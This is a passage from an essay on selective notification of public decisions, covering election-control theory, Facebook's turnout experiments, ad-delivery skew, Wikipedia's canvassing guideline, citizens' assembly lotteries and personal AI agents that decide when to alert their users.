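In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick turned this kind of influence into a mathematical problem. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) sets out the definitions and extends the results. In the model, the *chair* of an election knows how everyone would vote and can register up to *k* more people. *Control by adding voters* means choosing these people so that the chair's favourite becomes the only winner. If we read "registered" as "aware of the decision", the chair is a sender who can notify up to *k* more people.

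Suppose a town votes on what to do with the pub, and the option with the most votes wins, which is the *plurality* rule. For simplicity, everyone who hears about the vote takes part:

| | Keep the pub | Flats | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already know about the vote | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Don't know | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The pub wins whether the chair notifies no one (5 votes to 3 and 2) or everyone (9 votes to 7 and 5). But if the chair has three notices and sends them all to people who want flats, the flats win with 6 votes to the pub's 5 and the clinic's 2. Selective notice can therefore produce a result that neither silence nor full publicity would, but it can't produce every result. Three notices to the clinic's supporters would only bring the clinic level with the pub.

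A chair can easily control a plurality election by choosing whom to notify. The chair never gains by notifying anyone except supporters of the favoured option, so a program only has to notify as many of them as the limit allows and count the votes, which would take moments even for a whole country.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that *Condorcet voting* is harder to control. Under this rule, voters rank the options, and an option wins only if it beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote. Notifying people who rank flats first always helps the flats. After notifying all of them, the chair has to consider people who rank flats in the middle, each of whom helps the flats against some rivals and hurts them against others. With many options, finding a group to notify that makes the flats win is *NP-complete*, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Hemaspaandra and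 colleagues proved the same for *approval voting*, where voters say yes or no to each option.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. Hemaspaandra and colleagues also showed that a chair who only wants to stop an option from winning faces an easy problem under all three rules. To block a Condorcet winner, for example, the chair needs only one rival that can at least tie with it, and can check the rivals one at a time. Most planning decisions have just two options, to permit or refuse something. In such cases getting the chair's favourite to win is also easy, because the chair can notify the people who prefer it. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, and a town's actual choices may be much easier.

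Real senders, though, know less than the chair. They have to guess people's views, and most people ignore notices. If one supporter in ten responds, it takes about 30 notices to get the three extra votes for the flats, and a few of those will probably go to people who want to keep the pub.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues observe that the voting rules that let a chair make an option win by adding voters are exactly those that let a chair stop an option from winning by deleting voters. But unlike someone the county has struck off the register, someone who merely received no notice can still vote if a friend mentions the election.

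### Facebook's election messages

The best evidence that a platform's messages can change who takes part comes from an experiment Facebook ran on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how the roughly 61 million adult Americans who used the site that day were randomly divided into three groups. About 60 million saw a "social message" at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. It included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of people who had pressed it, and photos of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,044 saw the same message without the friends' photos, and a control group of 613,096 saw no message.

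People may press a button because they want their friends to think they voted, so the researchers also matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the social message than in the control group, or about one extra voter for every 250 people. Given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from roughly 0.06 to 0.72 points.

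The message without friends' faces had no measurable effect on turnout, and Bond and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt appeals that only give information. But the estimate was imprecise and was compatible with a true effect of half a percentage point in either direction. Nearly everyone on Facebook must also have known about the election already, so the message gave them little new information. A resident who has never heard of a planning application, however, can't respond to it without a notice.

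The message also affected people who hadn't seen it. For each close friend who received it, a person's chance of voting rose by about 0.22 percentage points, while more distant friends made no detectable difference. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out about 340,000 voters, 60,000 directly and 280,000 through their friends. These estimates are probably low, because the researchers assumed no effect on users they couldn't match to a voting record.

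*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. This time, the researchers separately tested a banner at the top of the page and posts in the feed about friends who had voted. They assigned 96% of people to both, 2% to the banner alone, 1% to the posts alone and 1% to neither, then matched about 15 million users to voting records from 13 states. Facebook also sent phone notifications to some people in the banner group, which brought extra people to the site. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted everyone assigned to each group, including people who never logged in.

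Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both messages and 73.91% among those assigned to neither. The 0.17-point gap could easily have been due to chance. After Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points, with a range of 0.03 to 0.44. Neither message had a clear effect by itself. Jones and colleagues estimated a total of about 270,000 extra votes, two-thirds of them from friends of the people who saw the messages.

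The second experiment supports the first, but not very strongly, and the two research teams overlapped and both included Facebook employees. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work without the company's help. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026) instead built an imitation of Facebook and asked 534 Americans about an invented special election in their state. Half of them saw three reminders to vote among the other posts. In that half, the number who said they had heard of the election rose from 55 to 131 out of 267, and the number who planned to vote rose from 141 to 162. In the other half, the number who planned to vote rose from 146 to 156, so the reminders added about four percentage points to the share planning to vote.

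These are intentions, which people often fail to carry out, and the election was fictional. But the experiment is closer to notice than Facebook's because the election was news to most participants. The reminders apparently persuaded people as well. The number of people who supported borrowing through a public bond rose from 68 to 103 in the group that saw the reminders, and by one in the other group. The first reminder mentioned a natural disaster in the participant's state, which may have made public spending more attractive.

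### Prompting only one side

Facebook chose at random which users to leave out when it showed a voting reminder. In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, an article for The New Republic, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2014) imagined that the choice was not random. In his scenario, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, favours one candidate in a close election. Facebook can predict people's politics from the pages they like, so it could show the reminder only to users who probably agree with Zuckerberg, and the extra votes could decide the result. Zittrain called this *digital gerrymandering*.

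His argument requires a prompt that raises turnout, which the experiments support, and a fairly good guess at who supports whom. Facebook wouldn't have to change anyone's mind or tell anyone anything false. The rest of the argument is supposition, since neither experiment tested a one-sided prompt and the researchers' records couldn't show which candidate gained.

The danger seems real but limited to close elections. Zittrain, like Bond and colleagues, mentions George W. Bush's victory by 537 votes in Florida in 2000. At the rate of the 2010 experiment, a platform could have reversed that result by prompting about 138,000 of Al Gore's supporters. If it guessed people's politics correctly only 80% of the time, it would have needed about 230,000 prompts, because some would have gone to Bush's supporters. Effects on friends would lower both figures if friends tend to agree politically. But even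 the 340,000 extra votes in 2010 came to only 0.14% of the voting-age population, and most elections are not that close.

Consultations are much easier to sway because so few people respond. Incerti's emails to renters, for example, produced nearly half of the comments in favour of housing.

There is little public evidence on whether a platform has ever prompted only one side. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* includes pictures of Google's home page on 27 October 2020, one with a voting reminder and one without. They show that the page was not the same for everyone, but not who saw which version or why. Epstein and colleagues run a system that records what appears on the computers of more than 17,000 volunteers, and write that it has documented every kind of partisan prompting they describe. But they also say they make "no specific claims" about whether platforms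 use reminders to manipulate votes. To make a strong case, researchers would need to compare how many people on each side received the reminder, after allowing for differences in age, place and time online.

A better-documented case comes from India, although it doesn't quite match Zittrain's. Around the end of 2015, the country's telecoms regulator, TRAI, was consulting on whether companies could charge different prices for access to different online content. The decision would affect Free Basics, a Facebook service offering free access to selected websites. Facebook sent users notifications asking them to message the regulator in support of "digital equality", according to Governance Now's *TRAI receives 18.72 lakh responses on net neutrality*. TRAI (2016) counted more than 1.35 million nearly identical comments from an address supporting Free Basics, and about 544,000 from Facebook's own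 mail domain, most of which also supported it. About 380,000 emails took the other side.

In a letter quoted by The Hindu, TRAI accused Facebook of turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". According to The Register (2016), Facebook admitted that it hadn't at first shown users the full text of TRAI's four questions. The Register understood that TRAI would ignore the form letters, while Governance Now quoted TRAI's chairman as promising the senders a chance to answer the questions properly. In February 2016 TRAI banned the kind of pricing Free Basics depended on.

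Facebook had therefore used its own notifications to flood a pending decision about its business with letters. None of these accounts shows that it picked users by their opinions, but the letter it wrote for them was one-sided, so this was partly a case of persuasion. The campaign was also highly visible, and it failed. A less visible one might do better, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect because they would have to notice that some users had not been notified.

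### Skews that nobody chose

A sender can end up telling mostly one group without meaning to. The computer scientist Muhammad Ali and colleagues showed this in a 2019 audit of Facebook's advertising system. They bought job advertisements and asked Facebook to show them all to the same broad audience. But the advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was about 85% female.

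Facebook's system predicts who will respond to each advertisement and uses the prediction to help decide who sees it. To test whether audiences were skewed only because of people's reactions, Ali and colleagues made some ad images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank picture but software could still read it. The audiences remained skewed, so Facebook's automatic reading of the images must have affected who received the ads.

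In a second audit, published in 2021, Ali and colleagues applied the method to political advertising. They found that Facebook tended to show a campaign's advertisements to people it inferred already agreed with the campaign, and charged more to reach those who didn't. A candidate trying to speak to both sides would therefore reach fewer opponents for the same money. In February 2025, in a case that drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements.

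None of these advertisements was a notice about a pending decision, but a council might easily buy one that was. Suppose it pays a platform to tell every adult in the borough about planned flats and asks for as many clicks as possible. If homeowners are more likely to click on planning news, the platform will probably show the advertisement mostly to them. Renters then don't hear about the flats, even though the council can truthfully say that it aimed at everyone and the platform that it favours nobody.

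Good intentions matter less once an operator can measure the skew in who is notified. An official who didn't know that her advertisement was missing renters has made a mistake, but if she sees the figures and buys the same advertisement again, she is choosing to leave them out.

### When selective notification is wrong

Every notice is selective, so telling only some people can't always be wrong. Telling only the people who agree with you can't always be wrong either. Parties spend election day reminding their own supporters to vote, and few people think they should also drive their opponents to the polls. Moms for Liberty publicly announced that it alerts parents who are likely to share its views on schools. Those parents have a right to turn up, and if they change the result, they do so by expressing opinions they already held.

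Some communities, such as Wikipedia, tell their members not to alert only those who share their view of a dispute. The practice is more accepted in elections, mainly because the other party does it too. Campaigns do it openly, and nobody relies on a party to tell its opponents when to vote.

A council is different because people do rely on it. If it writes only to residents who are likely to support the flats, it fails to give the others the notice it owes them. Publishing the list of recipients would help the others find out, but it would not put this right. It would also not be enough that a residents' group could send its own alerts, since the council would be leaving volunteers to do its job. Using an official list to benefit one side raises a similar problem. *Federal Agencies Use Internal List to Send Pro-Trump Email Blast Before Election* (Zhang, 2026) reported that US agencies used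 an internal list in November 2026 to send an email favourable to President Trump just before an election, and that experts said this probably broke federal law. That email was persuasion more than notice, but in both cases the government had the addresses because of its position.

McCubbins and colleagues' account of Congress suggests a defence of official favouritism. Elected legislators choose whom to favour in public, by passing a law, and every law favours somebody. This is a fair defence of a statute that gives farmers early notice of farming rules. The defence weakens over time, because the procedure can keep favouring the same groups after voters have replaced the legislators who wrote it. It doesn't cover an official who quietly leaves opponents off a mailing list, because no legislator voted to exclude them.

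Dominant platforms are a harder case. Nobody has a legal right to a voting reminder from Facebook, and a newspaper is free to urge only its own readers to vote. Zittrain thinks that American law should not forbid digital gerrymandering, because companies have a constitutional right to decide how they present information. He also doubts that the fear of losing users would restrain companies. Everyone could see the protest against an anti-piracy bill that Google put on its home page in 2012, but users of a personal feed have no standard version to compare theirs with.

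Epstein and colleagues add that rivals can't answer a message sent by the platform itself. An opposing party can't insert its own reminder into Facebook's system the way it can buy a second billboard. This is true of the feed but exaggerated for elections as a whole, since the losing side can still knock on doors, send texts and advertise elsewhere. American campaigns spent about $7 billion in 2012, according to figures in Jones and colleagues. By contrast, people rarely spend money on turnout for a planning application. If most people in a town hear about council business through a single app, there may be no rival at all, and a small bias in its alerts could matter more than a large one in a national campaign.

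Zittrain's remedy is to treat platforms as *information fiduciaries*, an idea he takes from the law professor Jack Balkin. Doctors and lawyers may not use the private facts they learn about people for their own purposes. Under a similar duty, a platform would promise not to personalise content to serve its own political aims. It would keep records of how it used personal data and let users see what their feed would look like without personalisation. Zittrain would make the scheme voluntary and reward companies for joining, perhaps with tax breaks.

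This would rule out Zittrain's imaginary Zuckerberg, but it wouldn't prevent the skews that Ali and colleagues found. Zittrain accepts that two people's feeds may differ because of their politics, as long as the system aims to give each of them what they want. A feed that shows planning notices to people who enjoy planning news meets that condition and still leaves out most renters. A duty to serve each user well doesn't require the system to make sure that a decision maker hears from everyone.

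A hidden sender can be a problem even if it owes the public nothing and has plenty of rivals. For example, the developer of the flats might secretly pay for a neighbourhood app that sends alerts about the scheme only to likely supporters. Sending the same alerts under its own name would be ordinary campaigning. Hiding its role prevents opponents from organising a reply and the council from judging the responses properly. TRAI could discount Facebook's letters because they came from recognisable addresses in identical words. If AI helps each supporter write a different letter, the council cannot tell from the letters that one company found all the writers. It would need to know who sent the alerts and how they chose the recipients.

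Concealment makes any selective notice worse, but a council's favouritism would be wrong even without it. Suppose a council publishes everything and sends an extra letter to renters, because they rarely hear about planning applications. That seems fair and, judging by the invented town, it could make the replies more representative. Yet renters there also favour the flats, and so might the council. A council trying to include people who are usually left out could therefore send the same letter to the same addresses as one trying to get its scheme approved.

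## What makes a notice impartial

Nobody could tell those two councils apart by reading one of their letters. Wikipedia, the volunteer-run online encyclopedia, has a similar problem. Its editors settle disputes in public discussions that anyone can join, so an editor who is losing an argument may be tempted to recruit friends. Wikipedia calls this *canvassing* and has a detailed guideline on which invitations are fair.

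### Wikipedia's four tests

Under the guideline, editors may tell others about a discussion in order to broaden it, but not in order to push the result one way. Nobody can see an editor's motives, so the guideline relies mainly on four things that people can check. Wikipedia summarises them in a table much like this one:

| Test | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Name for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
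| Scale | Limited posting | Mass posting | Excessive cross-posting ("spamming") |
| Message | Neutral | Biased | Campaigning |
| Audience | Nonpartisan | Partisan | Votestacking |
| Transparency | Open | Secret | Stealth canvassing |

A notice has to pass all four tests, and failing one is enough to make it inappropriate.

Telling more people is usually fairer, but Wikipedia's guide to publicising discussions gives two reasons for the limit on scale. Too many comments can overwhelm a discussion, and advertising minor discussions makes the major ones harder to spot. The guide also recommends neutral wording, plain English and a closing date.

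To pass the audience test, an editor can't choose people by their opinions. An editor who notifies the people who voted to delete an article last time must send the same notice to those who voted to keep it. The openness test is easy to pass because editors usually leave messages on public talk pages, where anyone can read them, but an editor who recruits people by private email fails it.

Suppose Wikipedia has an article about the closed pub, and an editor proposes deleting it. After a few days, three people have voted to delete it and one to keep it. A former regular at the pub then finds eight editors who call themselves *inclusionists*, meaning that they generally prefer to keep articles, and tells each of them about the discussion. Four of them vote to keep the article, so the count is now 5–3 for keeping it. His wording was neutral, he sent only eight messages, and everyone could see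 them. But he chose the eight editors for their opinions, so his messages count as *votestacking*.

Four typical voters would probably not have saved the article. *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (Mayfield and Black, 2019) reports that 55% of votes from 2005 to 2018 were to delete and 28% were to keep. On average, four such voters would have added about two votes to delete and one to keep.

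Some of Wikipedia's advice is less strict. *Survey notification/Solicit then inform*, a ready-made message for editors who may have invited others to a discussion, says that inviting people is fine, and so is encouraging them to take a side, as long as the editor mentions it on the discussion page. By that standard, the pub's former regular would have done nothing wrong if he had disclosed what he did. But whoever closed the debate would then have to guess how it would have gone without the four people he recruited.

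### What recruits do to a discussion

An administrator, who is an editor with extra powers, closes each deletion debate and is supposed to weigh the arguments instead of counting votes. But Mayfield and Black found that administrators followed the majority in 94.8% of the debates that weren't tied. Debates had averaged only 4.3 votes over the previous ten years, so two or three recruits could easily reverse a majority. People who want to keep an article also have an advantage, because the article stays if there is no consensus.

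The mix of people who turn up also predicts the result. In earlier work described in *Survival of the Notable* (2024), Huq and Ciampaglia sorted editors by their past votes into strong and weak inclusionists and deletionists, and found that the balance between these types in a debate strongly predicted its outcome. This doesn't prove that changing the mix would change the outcome, since a good article may attract more inclusionists.

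In a 2010 study, Lam and colleagues examined recruitment in 158,000 debates over deleting articles. They judged a decision by whether it lasted, so it counted against a decision if someone later re-created the deleted article or again proposed deleting the kept one. According to Mayfield and Black's summary, recruiting produced biased groups but did not hurt the quality of decisions. Mayfield and Black also don't list groups with many recruits among those that tended to decide well, so perhaps recruits made little difference either way.

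But this measure of quality can't be used to tell whether recruits changed the outcome. If the article on the pub was a borderline case, either decision might have lasted, so the former regular's recruits could have determined the outcome without making the decision look any worse. To find out how often recruits change the result, researchers would need to send invitations for some debates and not others, choosing at random, but Lam and colleagues had only records of past debates.

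### Experts and regulars

In a short blog post, *16th June 2008*, the software developer Simon Willison (2008) objected that Wikipedia's canvassing rule looked "designed to discourage the participation of subject experts". He thought the rule favoured people who enjoy Wikipedia's procedures.

The evidence on who takes part supports him. Geiger and Ford (2011), in *Participation in Wikipedia's Article Deletion Processes*, found that 74% of deletion debates had no first-time participants and that the articles' creators rarely joined in. In Mayfield and Black's data, half of all contributions came from 1,218 people, less than 1% of all participants.

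Regulars can also misjudge specialist subjects. Donna Strickland won a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in physics for her work on lasers. As Huq and Ciampaglia recount, Wikipedia had no article about her at the time because editors had rejected a draft, thinking she was not notable enough. A laser physicist might have told them that she was notable.

The best reply to Willison is that the guideline forbids choosing people for their opinions but expressly allows notices to editors known for their expertise in a field. An editor can also leave a neutral note for a *WikiProject*, a group of editors who work on one subject. The pub's former regular could have written to a project on pubs or local history.

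This doesn't fully answer the objection. A brewing historian who has never edited Wikipedia is not on any of its lists, and she is the kind of person Willison was worried about. Members of a project on pubs probably like having articles about pubs, so choosing people by subject can still produce a one-sided audience. But they joined before this dispute began, so the former regular could not have picked them to win it.

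A council can use the same distinction. It can ask a flood engineer to comment on the flats because she knows about drainage, but it should not pick the one engineer in five it expects to approve.

### Drawing names from a list

Wikipedia's Feedback Request Service also invites editors to discussions without anyone handpicking them. Editors join by adding their names to lists on topics such as biographies or history, and they set the most invitations they want in a month, which is one by default. When someone opens a *request for comment*, a discussion that seeks wider opinion, a bot invites people at random from the matching list. Taking part is optional. Editors may also invite people from the lists by hand, but they must choose them at random too.

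The bot draws names at random, but only from people who signed up, so any slant in the list carries over to the invitations. On a busy list, most people may use up their one invitation early in the month. The bot can then choose only from those who asked for more than one, who are probably the keenest. The editor who opens the discussion also picks its category, and if they pick the wrong one, the invitations go to people with no interest in the subject.

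Randomly chosen groups can be lopsided too. If a long list is evenly split between two camps, 20 random invitations will divide 13–7 or worse about a quarter of the time. But nobody controls which side benefits, and the differences should even out over many discussions.

The service has also been unreliable. In January 2024, an editor asked on Wikipedia's talk page on mass message senders for someone to warn subscribers to the policy list not to expect notifications for the foreseeable future. In June 2025, the service's page still invited people to sign up and named the same bot, with no warning that it might not be working. A subscriber who hears nothing can't easily tell whether the bot is broken or they just weren't drawn. People who rely on a council's alerts would have the same problem.

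### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, ordinary residents meet to study a question and make recommendations, as one did in Ireland before the country legalised abortion in 2018. Organisers typically use random selection twice, first to choose which households get a letter asking who is willing to serve, and then to choose members from the volunteers. Some kinds of people volunteer more readily than others, so the second lottery also has to meet quotas for features such as age, sex and region.

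Even sending the letters fairly takes care. German organisers first choose which municipalities to include, and they prefer to deal with only a few. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops methods for this choice that can also keep the number of letters in line with each municipality's size. Its tests used data from Germany's national assembly on nutrition.

Suppose organisers write to 5,000 homeowners and 5,000 renters, and 250 owners and 50 renters volunteer for an assembly with 15 seats for each group. In the second lottery, an owner who volunteered has an average chance of 6% of getting a seat, and a renter has 30%. But the chances can differ widely from one owner to the next, especially when there are several quotas and some people are harder to fit into a valid assembly. According to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), the methods then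 in use didn't guarantee volunteers any minimum chance.

In 2021, Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm in *Nature* that makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. It finds many possible assemblies that meet every quota, adjusts the probability of each to even out the volunteers' chances, and then draws one. If the quota for owners and renters were the only one, every owner would have a 6% chance and every renter a 30% chance.

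"As equal as possible" can mean different things. One version of the algorithm, *Leximin*, raises the lowest chance as far as it can, then the next lowest, and so on. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that Leximin does not limit the highest chances, which makes it vulnerable to people who lie about themselves. Even in the simple example, an owner could raise her chance from 6% to nearly 30% by claiming to rent. The alternative, *Minimax*, keeps the highest chances low but often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

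*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) instead makes the lottery as random as possible within the quotas. The quotas, which organisers have to justify anyway, then determine the whole lottery. Outsiders would have less to take on trust than if organisers also had to choose a definition of equality.

None of these algorithms can select people who didn't volunteer. The 15 renters in the example come from the 1% of invited renters who said yes, and they may differ from the other 99% in ways that no quota covers, such as how much they trust the council. If only 12 renters had volunteered, the organisers would have had to change the quota or send more letters.

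Quotas can also miss combinations of features. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* gives the example of young women, who may be scarce even when women and young people each have their fair share of seats. An assembly of 20 with ten women and ten people under 40 could consist of ten older women and ten younger men.

An assembly also can't replace notice to the people a decision affects. In a town of 10,000, an assembly of 30 would include about one resident in 333, so the nurse who rents a room behind the pub would almost certainly not be in it. After studying the plans, the assembly could tell the council what a cross-section of residents thinks of the flats, but somebody would still have to tell the nurse about the bin store.

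### The four tests and a personalised alert

Suppose the council uses an AI system to send alerts about the flats. The system picks the residents who seem most likely to reply and writes each of them a separate message.

An email sent to 50,000 people hardly feels like mass posting to any of them, because each person gets only one. A council has a duty to tell people, so sending too few alerts will usually be worse than sending too many. But people who get too many alerts stop reading them, much as editors lose track of major discussions among minor ones. The council should therefore track how many alerts each resident gets in a month, as well as how many it sends about the flats.

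Neutrality is harder to judge when people receive different messages. The system might tell owners that a developer wants to build 12 flats without parking, and tell renters that the same developer wants to offer 12 new homes to rent. Both statements could be true, and someone checking only one message might find nothing wrong with it, but comparing the two would show that they nudge owners to object and renters to approve.

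The audience for a notice could be partisan even if everyone in it got the same neutral message. In the invented town, alerting the likeliest responders made residents look opposed to flats that most of them wanted, although the system did not use anyone's opinions to select them. A Wikipedia editor who accidentally produced a skewed list could say they meant well, since the guideline is partly about motive. For software, it makes more sense to ask whether the selection rule favours one side, whatever the operator intended.

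Personalised alerts do worst on transparency. Wikipedia's editors can catch a votestacker because his messages are on public pages, and the guide to publicising discussions recommends a built-in tool that lists every page linking to a discussion. Email alerts leave no such public record. Each recipient sees only their own message, people who were not chosen see nothing, and only the operator can see the whole list. If the council bought the service from a company, even the council may not have the list.

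### What an outsider would need to see

The guide also recommends keeping a note of where editors have publicised a discussion and having someone uninvolved close it. A council could copy both practices, but it couldn't simply publish the names of everyone it alerted, because the list would reveal what the system had guessed about them. It could publish four other things. These are an inference from Wikipedia's tests, which Wikipedia did not write with AI alerts in mind:

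- the selection rule, including the data it uses, what it tries to predict, the cut-off score and the date when the operator set it
- the number of people in each group, and how many of them the system notified
- every version of the message, or a large random sample if there are thousands, with the groups that received each one
- the response rate in each group.

The counts and response rates would let an outsider work out why some people are missing from the replies. In the invented town, the council notified all 400 owners, 600 of the 1,600 renters and none of the other 8,000 residents, and it heard from 100 owners and 30 renters. If it reported only the replies, a reader might take the other residents' silence as a sign that they don't care about the flats, when the council had never notified them. The response rates were 25% for notified owners and 5% for notified renters, so at those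 rates renters would still be underrepresented even if the council notified all of them.

Publishing the messages side by side would expose the trick with the parking spaces. If a language model writes a new text for every resident, the operator should also publish the instructions it gave the model, since a sample of the messages could miss a slant that only a few residents saw.

The figures can hide differences within the groups chosen for reporting. A council might notify owners and renters at equal rates while missing nearly all the young renters, just as an assembly can meet its quotas for age and gender without including any young women. Dividing residents into smaller groups would help, but a count of one or two people can identify them, so the council would have to merge or hide the smallest groups.

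An operator could also publish false figures. A random sample of residents could be asked whether they received the alert. If the council says it notified 60% of renters, but only 30 out of 100 renters sampled can find the message in their email, the council should explain the difference. A small gap would be weak evidence of false figures, because some people will have deleted the message.

A campaign group doesn't owe the public this much information. It could still tell the council that it had alerted only its supporters, as Wikipedia's ready-made message suggests. The council would then know why 200 similar letters had arrived in one week.

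The selection rule would also help distinguish the council that wants to include renters from the one that wants their support. Both send renters an extra letter about the flats, so their figures could be identical for this decision but would probably differ over 20 decisions. A council that wants to include renters would send the extra letter every time, even when it plans to demolish rented homes and can expect most renters to object. A council that sends the letter only when renters are likely to agree with it is votestacking.

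## Serving the user: personal agents that choose when to ask

A council that controls the mailing list can choose to write to renters only when they are likely to agree with it. Several writers have proposed a system with no central list. Each resident would have a personal agent that followed pending decisions for her, dealt with the routine ones and asked her when it was unsure. The agent would work for her, not the council, so it would have no reason to hide the flats from her.

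### From voting avatars to governance agents

Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, called such agents *voting avatars* and hoped they would solve low turnout. When Madrid let residents vote online on plans for one of its main squares, only 8% of eligible voters took part. Grandi explains the idea with a story about Sylvia, who receives a list of public votes every morning and usually ignores it. Her avatar reads about the issues, consults other people's avatars and votes for her. It has learned her views from her emails, her social media and the few votes she still casts herself each month. One evening she finds that it has suggested voting against visas for refugees from Mars because it relied on dubious sources she had once looked at out of curiosity. They discuss the suggestion for five minutes, and she corrects the avatar.

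Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would give every citizen an agent that votes on every bill. Each citizen decides how much freedom the agent has and when to step in. Lavi worries that people could manipulate the agents through the media the agents learn from, and that digital votes are harder to keep secret. Her greatest worry is that the leaders who set up the scheme would have to give up their own power. She has no real solution, and argues only that a slight chance of success is better than none.

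In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more specific proposal for *decentralised autonomous organisations*, or DAOs, whose members vote using digital tokens. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he sees limited attention as their basic problem, since members may face thousands of proposals on unrelated subjects. Members can hand their votes to a representative, but they then lose their influence and a few representatives gain a lot. Buterin would instead give each member a private language model trained on their own writing. The model would vote for them by default, and ask them when it was unsure what they would want and the issue was important.

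Caputo imagines agents that attend local government proceedings and speak for residents who have no time to go. He also thinks agents would bring substantial benefits even if they did nothing more than tell people about the issues most relevant to them. This version requires much less trust, since the agent never speaks for anyone. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from the newsletter Free Systems, combines the two roles. Its agents watch council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect their users and file comments for them.

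### A rule for when to interrupt

These agents all need a way to tell which decisions are worth a person's time. Researchers in human-computer interaction were working on a similar problem long before language models. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces it to Eric Horvitz, who treated an alert as a decision under uncertainty. The system weighs the importance of the message and the harm from a delay against the disruption to someone who may be busy, and it can wait for a better moment. If comments on a planning application are due within 21 days, for example, an agent could hold the alert until the user has a free evening before the deadline.

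*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies the same idea to programming assistants, which should interrupt only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost and otherwise stay silent. For a pending decision, the rule might be to alert the user if

*p* × *S* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that her response changes the outcome, *S* is how much she has at stake and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose reading an alert and replying takes the night nurse ten minutes, and she values her time at £15 an hour. The interruption then costs £2.50. Her agent might compare three decisions like this:

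| Decision | Her stake | Chance her response changes it | Value of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the bin store goes under her window | £10,000 | 1 in 50 | £200 |
| A citywide vote on a tax | £10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10p |
| The colour of the bricks | £20 | 1 in 10 | £2 |

The agent would tell her only about the bin store. She has just as much at stake in the tax vote, but the alert about it is worth only 10p because so many other people are voting.

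If the agent can respond without her, asking is useful only when it would have got her answer wrong. If it could write to the council about the bin store and is 95% sure what she would want to say, asking her is worth 5% of £200, or £10, so it should still ask. At 99% the value falls to £2, so it should write without asking. Buterin's two conditions, that the agent is unsure and that the issue is important, therefore work better as numbers to multiply than as separate tests, because a small doubt is enough reason to ask when the issue is very important.

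Users may also want a limit on interruptions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) caps the number of questions an agent may ask and penalizes a question more heavily if the agent could have found the answer itself. If the nurse allowed two alerts a month, her agent would have to save them for the two most valuable decisions, without knowing what would come up next week.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. The Californian councils passed almost everything they voted on, so a single letter probably has much less than a 1 in 50 chance of stopping a building. A request to move a bin store is smaller, but no one seems to have measured how often councils agree to such requests. The formula also leaves out other uses of an alert, such as giving the nurse time to look for another room.

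### The votes an agent would ignore

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs pointed out that voting in a large election seems to take more effort than it is worth to the voter, because one vote rarely decides the result. Grandi suspects that this explains the low turnout in Madrid. Most people don't do this calculation before they vote, but a personal agent would do it every time. If the agent served only its user's self-interest, it would tell her about the bin store but not about the election.

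If everyone had such an agent, turnout would fall until voting became worthwhile again. Suppose forecasters expect a citywide vote to split evenly, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The chance that one extra vote decides the result is then about 4 divided by the number of votes cast, or 1 in 100,000 if 400,000 people vote. If everyone has £10,000 at stake and an interruption costs £2.50, an alert is worth sending only when that chance is at least 1 in 4,000. Turnout would therefore have to fall to 16,000, with 96% of the 400,000 staying at home.

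In a real city, the 16,000 would mostly be people with more than £10,000 at stake or with plenty of free time. Brighouse and Fleurbaey might welcome the first group, since they think people should have power in proportion to their stakes. But the second group would include many retired people, who already speak at planning meetings more than others. Measuring stakes in pounds would also favour the rich, because a £500 rent rise may matter more to the nurse than £10,000 does to a wealthy landlord.

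One reply to Downs is that people vote out of civic duty. An agent could allow for this by adding a fixed amount to the value of an alert about an election, regardless of the chance that the user's vote would change the result. That would solve the problem for general elections but not for most consultations, since few people feel a duty to comment on every planning application.

People may also vote to express what they believe, as they might cheer for a team without expecting to affect the score. If so, an agent that votes for them takes away what they valued about voting. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people's choices about what to hand over to AI depended partly on what they got from doing the activity themselves, as well as on trust and money. It suggests letting users choose when an agent must get their approval. A user could then tell her agent to always ask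 about elections and school closures, and never about brick colours.

The last reply is that voters care about other people. If the tax would leave each of 500,000 residents £200 better off, it would be worth £100 million to the city, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the vote would be worth £1,000. But if the voter is only 60% likely to pick the better side, the expected benefit is 60% of £1,000 minus 40% of £1,000, or £200, which is as much as the alert about the bin store was worth.

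A large vote is worth an alert because of its benefit to the group, but only for users who care about strangers. The agent has to find out how much its user cares, and her past clicks don't show this reliably. If the designer counts only money, the agent will act selfishly even for users who aren't selfish.

### An experiment with 746 people

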